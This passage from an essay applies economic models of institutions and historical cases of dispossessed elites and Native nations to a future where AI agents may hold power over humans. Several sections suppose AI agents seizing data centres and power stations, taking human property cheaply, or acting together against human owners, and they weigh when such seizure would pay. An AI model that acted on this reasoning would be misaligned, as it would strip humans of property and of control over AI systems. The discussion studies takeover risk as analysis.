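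The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mostly sides with Acemoglu and colleagues on the data. The main patterns hold without the African countries, the subject of much of the dispute, and when death rates are capped at 250 per thousand a year. But the Academy advises taking the estimated effect of institutions "with a grain of salt", because besides laws, settlers brought skills and schooling, which may have made their descendants richer. *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper The Colonial Origins* (2024), a statistics blog post published after the prize, reports economists' continuing doubts and notes that the data also fit other theories.

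Other evidence doesn't depend on settlers' deaths. Among former European colonies, those that were more urban in 1500 tend to be poorer today. An urban share 5 percentage points higher in 1500 goes with an income about a third lower today. Countries that Europeans never colonised show no such reversal, which makes climate or geography a less likely cause. Within India, farming became more productive after independence in regions where the British had given cultivators rights to their land.

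Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson also studied democracy directly in a 2019 paper. Countries tend to democratise after their incomes fall, so an ordinary recovery could look like a benefit of democracy. After allowing for this, they estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 per cent over the following 25 years.

On the whole, the evidence is good that colonial rule left lasting differences in income, and fairly good that institutions explain part of them. It doesn't show how much of the differences is due to secure property in particular.

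### Whether liberties sustain themselves

In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson describe a virtuous circle in which widely spread power and widely spread property protect each other. In *On Democracy and Capitalism*, Koppl (2024) doubts that the circle is so dependable, drawing on the economist Gerhard Wegner. Wegner points out that Germany adopted capitalism but not democracy early in the nineteenth century, to keep up with rival states. Democracy arrived after the First World War, at the same time as capitalist institutions weakened. Thirteen European countries that started out as democracies in that period ended up under authoritarian rule.

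The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences is more optimistic, since all 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. But comparing only those two years misses any loss of democracy in between, as in Germany, which was a democracy in both years but a dictatorship under Hitler.

Koppl thinks that wealth usually comes before liberty. British workers' wages rose during the Industrial Revolution, before most workers could vote. Richer people could then support the movements that won them new rights. Acemoglu and Robinson also treat wealth as a source of de facto power, so their view is closer to Koppl's than it looks. If Koppl is right, people who lose their incomes could also lose the means to defend their liberties.

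Acemoglu and Robinson gave more weight to this danger in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They describe liberty as a narrow corridor between a state too weak to stop violence and a state too strong for its citizens to control. When the state gains new powers, citizens have to find new ways to organise and to restrain it. They call this race the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must keep running to stay in the same place. They don't say exactly how wide the corridor is, so it is easier to tell that a country has left it than to predict that it will.

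### When the state no longer needs people

AI could give the state a long lead in that race. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have served their people partly because they depended on them. A state that needed willing soldiers, for example, had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and they may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may have mattered more than elections. They suggest that it is hard to notice because every state so far has had it.

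They expect AI to weaken it in several ways at once. States would need their citizens' taxes less, as oil states already do. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders out of sympathy for a crowd, and better surveillance could help states stop protests before they began. If AI systems also drafted laws and decided cases, people might no longer understand the rules they lived under.

This could happen without anyone planning it, even while elections continued. A country that kept human officers and officials might fall behind rivals that replaced them with AI, and many rulers would welcome staff who never took bribes or built up a following of their own.

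In the model of the vote, the poor could expect 50 from a revolt. Automated police and soldiers would push that figure towards zero. The elite would then not need to offer money or votes, however poor or angry the population became.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes several objections. One is that people who lose their wages may still own property, as Trammell and Patel also assume. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and humans could tax whatever was left. At least a few humans would stay rich and could pay AIs to manage their money.

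This objection is a good reply to the claim that lost wages alone would leave all humans powerless. But it assumes that the state keeps enforcing shareholders' claims and that humans still run the tax office, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. It works best while some humans still control the police and the army.

The notes also discuss how the last few powerful humans could lose control. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies could consult AIs that told them the truth, and there would be few enough of them to make a deal. According to the notes, if AIs do what their developers intend, a handful of people would probably end up with most of the power, and it is about ten times less likely that every human would lose power.

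That seems right, as long as the AIs are obedient. But it gives ordinary owners little reassurance, because a small human elite with a loyal robot army would have nothing to fear from them either. The notes accept the risk of such an elite and reject only the further conclusion that AIs would rule everyone.

A third objection is that a slow loss of power would give people time to notice and respond, perhaps with AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that companies which profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits to influence governments and public opinion. By the time most people felt the loss, they would have less money and fewer ways to disrupt the economy.

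In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new machines raised most people's living standards only when workers and citizens were strong enough to claim a share. They want companies to develop AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. This policy might preserve some of workers' de facto power, because employers would still need them and they could still strike. It would have to come before AI agents did nearly all the work.

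### Winning rights while the threat lasts

The model suggests that humans should ask for lasting power instead of payments if they could see that AI agents were about to stop depending on them, because payments would stop once humans could no longer threaten the AI agents. Votes that secured 10 a year would still be worth 100, compared with 10 for a single payment of 10.

But the model assumes that nobody can cancel the vote once the poor have it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defends that assumption by arguing that voters form parties and unions, which fight to keep democracy, and gain more control over the army. Humans facing AI rulers might have neither advantage. If the rulers had a 30 per cent chance each year of cancelling the votes for good, the votes would be worth only 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 27. In the example, any yearly risk above about 11 per cent makes votes worth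 less than the 50 that a revolt would bring. The freed slaves of the American South won the vote while federal troops protected them, and lost most of its benefits after the troops left.

A binding promise might therefore serve humans better than votes. AI agents able to make one would prefer it too, because they could keep all political power while giving humans just enough income to prevent a revolt.

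The political replacement effect suggests that the years of transition could be the most dangerous. AI agents that were powerful but could still lose to humans would have reason to seize the data centres and power stations that humans could use to regain control, even if doing so reduced output. Fully secure agents would not have this reason, though they might still want the property for its income.

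### Who would count as most people?

Like impersonal rules, inclusive institutions among AI agents could leave humans out. Human institutions have often excluded people in this way. Koppl notes that Mississippi's constitution of 1832 gave the vote to all free men without serious criminal convictions, while the state still had slavery. The settler colonies that score well in the study of European deaths protected settlers' farms, but many of those farms were on land taken from native people, and much of the native population did not survive.

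Letting humans vote might not protect their property either. AI agents that can copy themselves would soon outnumber humans, who would then resemble the rich minority in the model of the vote, with the AI majority setting taxes. In the model, the majority stops raising taxes when the rich would otherwise move their capital out of its reach. Human owners would find it hard to move their capital if they depended on AI agents to run it.

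Acemoglu and Robinson discuss one group that gained the vote without seriously threatening revolution. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they could not have overthrown the government. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute women's suffrage mostly to changing social attitudes, and add that it did little to move money from the rich to the poor. AI agents might likewise accept human claims that require them to give up little, such as claims to houses and modest savings. They would lose far more by accepting human ownership of most of the world's data centres.

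## What became of owners who lost political power

Some groups have already held valuable property that they could no longer defend, which is roughly the position human owners would be in under AI rulers. They include ruling classes that lost power at home and peoples who met a far stronger society. Many of them also lost money through bad investments or falling rents, but we can learn little from those losses about how rulers treat weak owners.

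### Aristocrats, slave-owners and samurai

In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in the United Kingdom, and their members still dominated the cabinet. Their power faded as more men gained the vote, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its right to block laws indefinitely. The state took their property mainly through taxes on inheritance, whose top rate rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. Owners got no compensation, but they had time to prepare, because the tax fell due only when an owner died and a family could avoid it by giving the land to heirs several years before.

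Irish landlords lost their estates faster, but the government paid them. Their tenants had organised rent strikes and sometimes attacked landlords' agents, and British ministers wanted peace in Ireland. Under a 1903 law, the government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12 per cent bonus for selling.

A revolt in Jamaica and the reform of Parliament had weakened British slave-owners by 1832, but they were still paid for giving up their claims to other human beings. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to free about 800,000 people and set aside £20 million for the owners. That was roughly 40 per cent of a year's government spending, and a little under half of what officials reckoned the enslaved people would have sold for. The freed people got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without wages until 1838. The owners did well partly because they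 still had relatives and friends in Parliament, and partly because London merchants had lent money against the plantations and would also have lost if Parliament had paid nothing.

American slave-owners show how much the timing of a settlement can matter. In 1862 Congress paid owners in Washington, D.C., up to $300 for each person it freed. Owners in the Confederate states fought on, lost the war and got nothing. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment banned any later compensation.

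Japan's samurai, a hereditary warrior class, lost their incomes within a decade. Their lords had paid them yearly stipends in rice. The government that took power in 1868 inherited these stipends, which took up about a third of its spending. It taxed them in 1873 and replaced them in 1876 with bonds worth between five and fourteen years' income. A samurai on the smallest stipend got fourteen years' worth at 7 per cent interest, which paid 98 per cent of his old income. The greatest lords got five years' worth at 5 per cent, which paid only a quarter. Inflation soon reduced what the bonds could buy. Some samurai rebelled, and an army of conscripts defeated the largest revolt in 1877.

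Former samurai ran the government that did this, so sharing a background with the owners did not stop them from taking the property. But that background probably helps explain why they paid compensation. The compensation also gave the old lords a reason to want the new state to survive, since only that state would pay the interest.

French nobles who left the country during the Revolution fared worse than those who stayed. In August 1789 the National Assembly ended many of the nobles' privileges, but it told peasants to buy out many of the dues they owed, often for twenty or more times the yearly amount. Few peasants paid, and in 1793 the government cancelled the remaining dues without compensation. By then it was also selling the estates of nobles who had fled abroad, some of whom had joined foreign armies fighting France. Most nobles stayed, and many kept most of their land. By one rough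 estimate, the nobility as a whole lost about a fifth of its land.

Foreign armies restored the French monarchy in 1814 and again in 1815, but the king did not return estates that the revolutionaries had sold, because the buyers were numerous and would have resisted. In 1825 the government granted the former owners bonds with a total face value of up to a billion francs. The nobles got some of their wealth back more than thirty years after losing it, once foreign allies had put a friendly ruler on the throne.

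### Protections that departing rulers write for themselves

White South Africans kept almost all their property when they lost power in 1994. They negotiated the change while they still controlled the army. According to *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2018), the terms included a place in government for the outgoing National Party for five years, a veto for whites in some areas over local policies that affected them, and a clause protecting soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. Two decades later, black South Africans earned on average a sixth of what white South Africans earned.

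The constitution allows the state to take land for public purposes, but it requires "just and equitable" compensation. The new government set out to transfer 30 per cent of white-owned farmland within five years. More than twenty years later, its programmes had transferred only about a tenth, mostly through purchases. In 2021 a constitutional amendment to allow the state to take land without payment won 204 of the 267 votes it needed in the National Assembly. A law signed in January 2025 now lets the state pay nothing in certain cases, such as when the owner has abandoned the land.

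Albertus and Menaldo think such deals are common. Of the countries that became democracies between 1800 and 2006, 66 per cent began with a constitution that a dictatorship had designed. The old rulers usually decide who drafts the constitution and when the first elections take place. They can reserve seats for themselves, draw electoral districts in their favour, protect property and forbid prosecutions for past crimes. Even rulers taken by surprise can do some of this. After Tunisia's president fled in 2011, Beji Caid Essebsi, who had served the old regime, led the interim government and helped set voting rules that favoured small parties, many of them remnants of the former ruling party. He won the presidency in 2014.

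Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why the new rulers obey such a constitution once they hold power. Changing it often takes a two-thirds vote of the legislature, and people who dislike a clause may not agree on what should replace it. A government that ignores one part of the law may frighten groups that rely on other parts. The old elite can also use its money to finance parties and newspapers. Finally, the constitution gives the army and the old elite something to coordinate around, and fear of a coup restrains elected politicians even if no coup happens.

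Myanmar shows that the threat can be real. The army wrote a constitution that gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament, just enough to block amendments. Its opponents won the elections of 2015 and 2020 by large margins, and in February 2021 the army seized power again.

In *Dealing with Dictators* (2014), Albertus and Menaldo argue that departing dictators in many countries have solved the commitment problem, contrary to the view that an elite can't trust promises once it has given up power. Their *Gaming Democracy* (2014) adds that rich people may even prefer a democracy where this problem is solved to a dictatorship, because no reliable institution can stop a dictator who turns on them.

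### How long the protections last

Albertus and Menaldo followed 80 periods, across 49 countries, in which a democracy operated under a dictatorship's constitution. By 2006 the country had amended the constitution in 50 of these cases, though many amendments had little to do with the old elite's advantages. In 8 others, democracy collapsed before any change, and in the remaining 22 the original text was still in force. In a separate count of major changes, Albertus and Menaldo found only 12 sets of amendments that gave ordinary voters more power. They also found 26 constitutions that countries replaced entirely, though some of the new ones also favoured elites. Spain's 1978 constitution, for example, strengthened property rights.

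The old dictator's death raises the estimated rate of constitutional change by 156 per cent, allowing for income, natural resources and the size of the army. Albertus and Menaldo think this is because the old elite then finds it harder to act together, and younger politicians have no crimes of their own to hide. As a check, they looked at caretaker leaders who had held office briefly before the first elections, and found that their deaths made no clear difference. A sharp economic slump also raises the rate of change, but only if the dictator is already dead.

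These figures measure changes to constitutions, not seizures of property, so they don't show how long an owner's land stayed safe. An elite strong enough to write the constitution may also be strong enough to protect its land without one. South Africa doesn't fit the theory precisely, according to Daily Maverick, a South African news site. An elected assembly wrote the final constitution of 1996, although it had to follow principles that the parties had agreed on before the first free election.

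The new rulers may also have had their own reasons to keep property safe. Cyril Ramaphosa, who helped design the constitution, became one of the richer men in South Africa and later its president. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) argue that rulers who own assets and may lose office want secure property because they may later need the protection themselves. They present evidence that this improves property rights in countries without democracy, even where the law does little to stop a ruler from taking things. Assadi makes a similar argument about AI agents that expect to become obsolete. Rulers lack this reason to protect property if they expect to stay in power, or if they can write a rule that protects only former rulers.

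### When settlers bought land and when they took it

The United States often paid Native American nations for land before it began taking most of what it wanted by force. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) explains the change by what each side stood to lose from fighting compared with bargaining. War destroys lives and property, so two sides that understand each other's strength can usually find a price that leaves both better off than fighting.

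Suppose settlers value a valley at 100 and the tribe living there values it at 60. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost the settlers 30 and the tribe 10. The settlers can expect 50 − 30 = 20 from war, so they would do better to buy the valley for anything less than 80. The tribe can also expect 30 − 10 = 20 from war, so it would do better to sell for anything more than 20.

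If the settlers become stronger and have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they will pay at most 50, and the tribe will accept as little as 2. The two sides can still agree, but at a much lower price. Wood's *The elasticity of force* (1992), a thesis on American Indian treaties, concludes that the United States used its superior force in this way to pay less.

Finally, suppose the government sends an army that taxpayers elsewhere pay for. War then costs the settlers nothing. They will pay no more than 20, and the tribe will still accept 2, so the total gain from a sale is only 18. In the first situation it was 60. If V is the land's value to the settlers, W its value to the tribe, p the settlers' chance of winning, and c and k the costs of war to the settlers and the tribe, the total gain from a sale is

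(1−p)(V−W) + c + k.

The sides trade if this exceeds the cost of making and enforcing a treaty. If that cost is 25, they trade in the first two situations and fight in the third.

The history broadly fits this reasoning. According to an account quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties with Native nations far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and their number rose sharply after the Civil War. Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* cites Anderson and McChesney's figure that the United States had paid about $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century.

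Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted a fight usually had to do the fighting themselves or rely on a local militia. A standing army shifted that burden to other people. It also created officers whose promotions and budgets depended on war, and General Sherman wrote in 1866 of needing a "decent excuse" for one. Another cause, according to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, was that the Plains peoples moved with the bison herds. This made it harder for them to enforce a claim to any particular piece of land, so sales were harder to arrange.

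The count of treaties and battles has a serious weakness, because it treats a treaty signed under threat as trade. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, or about six cents an acre, and the government then did not pay as promised. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), find that deals ranged from free exchange to outright theft, with no sharp line between voluntary and forced ones. Treaty terms got worse as the United States became stronger, and even a few settlers in a neighbouring area sped up the loss of land. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020) also stresses that relations could be coercive without open war.

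The army also grew at the same time as railways, immigration and settlement on the Plains, so the dates alone can't show how much of the violence it caused. But the logic still explains why weak owners can get little for their property. A buyer will pay at most (1−p)V + c, which is what they would lose by choosing war instead. That limit would be close to zero for AI agents that were sure to win (p = 1) and would lose almost nothing by fighting (c near 0). They might buy human property peacefully, with signed contracts, and pay almost nothing for it.

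### The Cherokees

The Cherokees of the American Southeast appear as sellers of land in a count of treaties. By the late 1820s they had farms, a newspaper, a constitution modelled on the US one, and treaties that recognised their land. Georgia wanted that land, especially after prospectors found gold. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it.

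In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without their government's approval, signed a treaty giving up the nation's remaining eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Their principal chief, John Ross, organised a petition against it that thousands signed. The Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 people to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

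Assadi argues that expelling the Cherokee was a mistake even by selfish standards. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native peoples to take up modern farming, which might have left them needing only a tenth of their land. The United States could then have obtained the rest without a war. In Assadi's view, Jackson abandoned this approach out of racism and because the government could not keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes learned not to trust American promises, which made later wars longer and more expensive.

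The Georgians who got the land did not bear most of those later costs. This fits Anderson and McChesney's account, in which people can gain from a seizure that harms their country as a whole if others bear the consequences. AI agents might face the same temptation if one group of them could take human property and leave the rest to deal with the loss of trust.

Daniel Filan raised a related worry on AXRP. Each AI might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize human property, but once one tried, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 agents each had that chance independently, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would try. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed its settlers.

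### Princes, conquistadors and Tasmania

Assadi claims more broadly that conquerors rarely take everything. The Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family into Spanish nobles. The Mongols are said to have considered killing the people of northern China and turning their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands and titles through the British Raj, until after independence.

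The Indian princes were safe because they were useful to Britain. In the 1840s and 1850s the British annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 they took over Awadh, a large and rich state. Many princes nevertheless helped the British put down the great rebellion of 1857, and the next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights. From then on, more than 500 princes governed about two fifths of India's territory, which saved Britain the expense of governing it.

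Independent India needed the princes less. Its army took over Hyderabad, the richest princely state, in 1948. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed the former princes yearly payments in return for giving up their states. In 1970 a bill to end the payments failed by one vote in the upper house, and the Supreme Court then struck down an attempt to end them by decree. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a large majority in 1971 and amended the constitution that December to end the payments. The guarantee had lasted less than 22 years, ending once a government had the votes to repeal it, because the princes no longer had armies that could make repeal dangerous.

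Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything benefited those who took it. The British settled there in 1803, and by the 1820s their sheep were spreading across Aboriginal hunting grounds. The fighting that followed killed more than 200 colonists and several times as many Aboriginal people. In the early 1830s the colonial government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Thousands of Tasmanians today trace their ancestry to the island's first people.

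Assadi argues that Tasmania was unusual because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never belonged to the same system of property. Assadi also says the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate, but this is doubtful. The colonial agent George Augustus Robinson spent years persuading the surviving bands to leave, and in 1846 exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with the governor and kept their side of it.

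Assadi infers from these cases that AIs would be most likely to seize human property if a separate and extremely powerful AI society met human society suddenly, with no shared law. On AXRP, he put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

The Cherokees' removal counts against this inference, because sudden contact and the absence of shared law can't explain it. By then the Cherokees had dealt with Europeans and their descendants for well over a century, adopted many American institutions and won in an American court.

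These cases are better explained by whether the conquerors needed the people they conquered. Spain, the Mongols and the Raj wanted labour and taxes from the large populations they took over, and they needed local nobles or officials to help them rule. In Georgia and Tasmania, newcomers wanted the land without the people on it. Georgia's planters brought enslaved workers, and Tasmania's sheep farmers used convicts. AI agents that did nearly all the work themselves would be more like the settlers. Growing up under a shared legal system might still help human owners, but in most of the reassuring examples the conquerors also needed their subjects.

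### Is humanity in the position of the aristocracy?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares humanity to the landowners of the eighteenth century. When the Industrial Revolution began, they controlled the government and held most of the capital, which industry needed in large amounts. Yet within a century or two they had become minor figures or worse. Millidge thinks this happened mainly because other people built and owned the new industries. If newcomers keep even 1 per cent of the economy in each round of growth, the existing owners' share falls to about half after 70 rounds. He expects humans to lose economic control to AIs in a similar way, even if nobody robs them and they become much richer.

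Some readers replied that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. They have a good case in Britain, where the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 per cent of England. Both sides can be right, since a family can keep a fortune while its share of the country's wealth shrinks. But a shrinking share would also leave human owners with less money to spend on influence, so a peaceful decline could make them easier to rob later.

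The British example also overstates how often owners kept their wealth after losing political power. England and Scotland had only 322 peers between them when they united in 1707, and people who talk about rich heirs usually mean the descendants of families like these. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles. Many were poor, and most of their descendants don't live on rents today. The Bolsheviks seized the estates of Russia's nobles without compensation. A list of owners whose fortunes survived would also leave out England's Jews and the Templars.

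Assadi's test has a similar bias. He asks how often a stronger society took everything, so a people who lost nine tenths of their land would not count. When Filan pressed him on partial seizures, Assadi agreed that they can make economic sense, and he called Jefferson's plan economically rational without calling it just. He expects AIs to own most property eventually in any case. He thinks that humans who fought a war with AIs might end up like the Cherokees, with some property but less than they were entitled to.

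### What former elites had that humans might lack

Even the owners who fared well relied on advantages that humans under AI rule might not have. Former samurai could still work as officials, teachers, police officers and soldiers, and the new Japanese state needed people who could read and keep accounts. Passive human owners would have no such skills to offer.

Many former elites also had relatives among the new rulers. In Britain, landed families married into banking and industrial ones, so a harsh tax on estates would have fallen on some ministers' grandchildren. AI agents would have no human relatives to inherit from. If developers had successfully trained AI agents to care about people, that concern might replace family ties, but it would have to survive in every later generation of agents.

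Allies abroad also helped. Foreign armies put the French king back on his throne. White South Africans could expect Western investors to object to large seizures, much as Mexico's oil companies had hoped for help from Washington. Under AI rulers, humans could look abroad for help only if some country remained under human control, or if a rival group of AI agents had its own reasons to protect them.

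Finally, the new rulers in these cases were human, like the owners they replaced. They could buy an estate, marry into an old family, or lose office and become private owners themselves, as Ramaphosa or a British cabinet minister could. A law that took property from former rulers might therefore be used against them later. But shared humanity did little to protect the Cherokees or the Tasmanians, whose conquerors never expected to be in their place.
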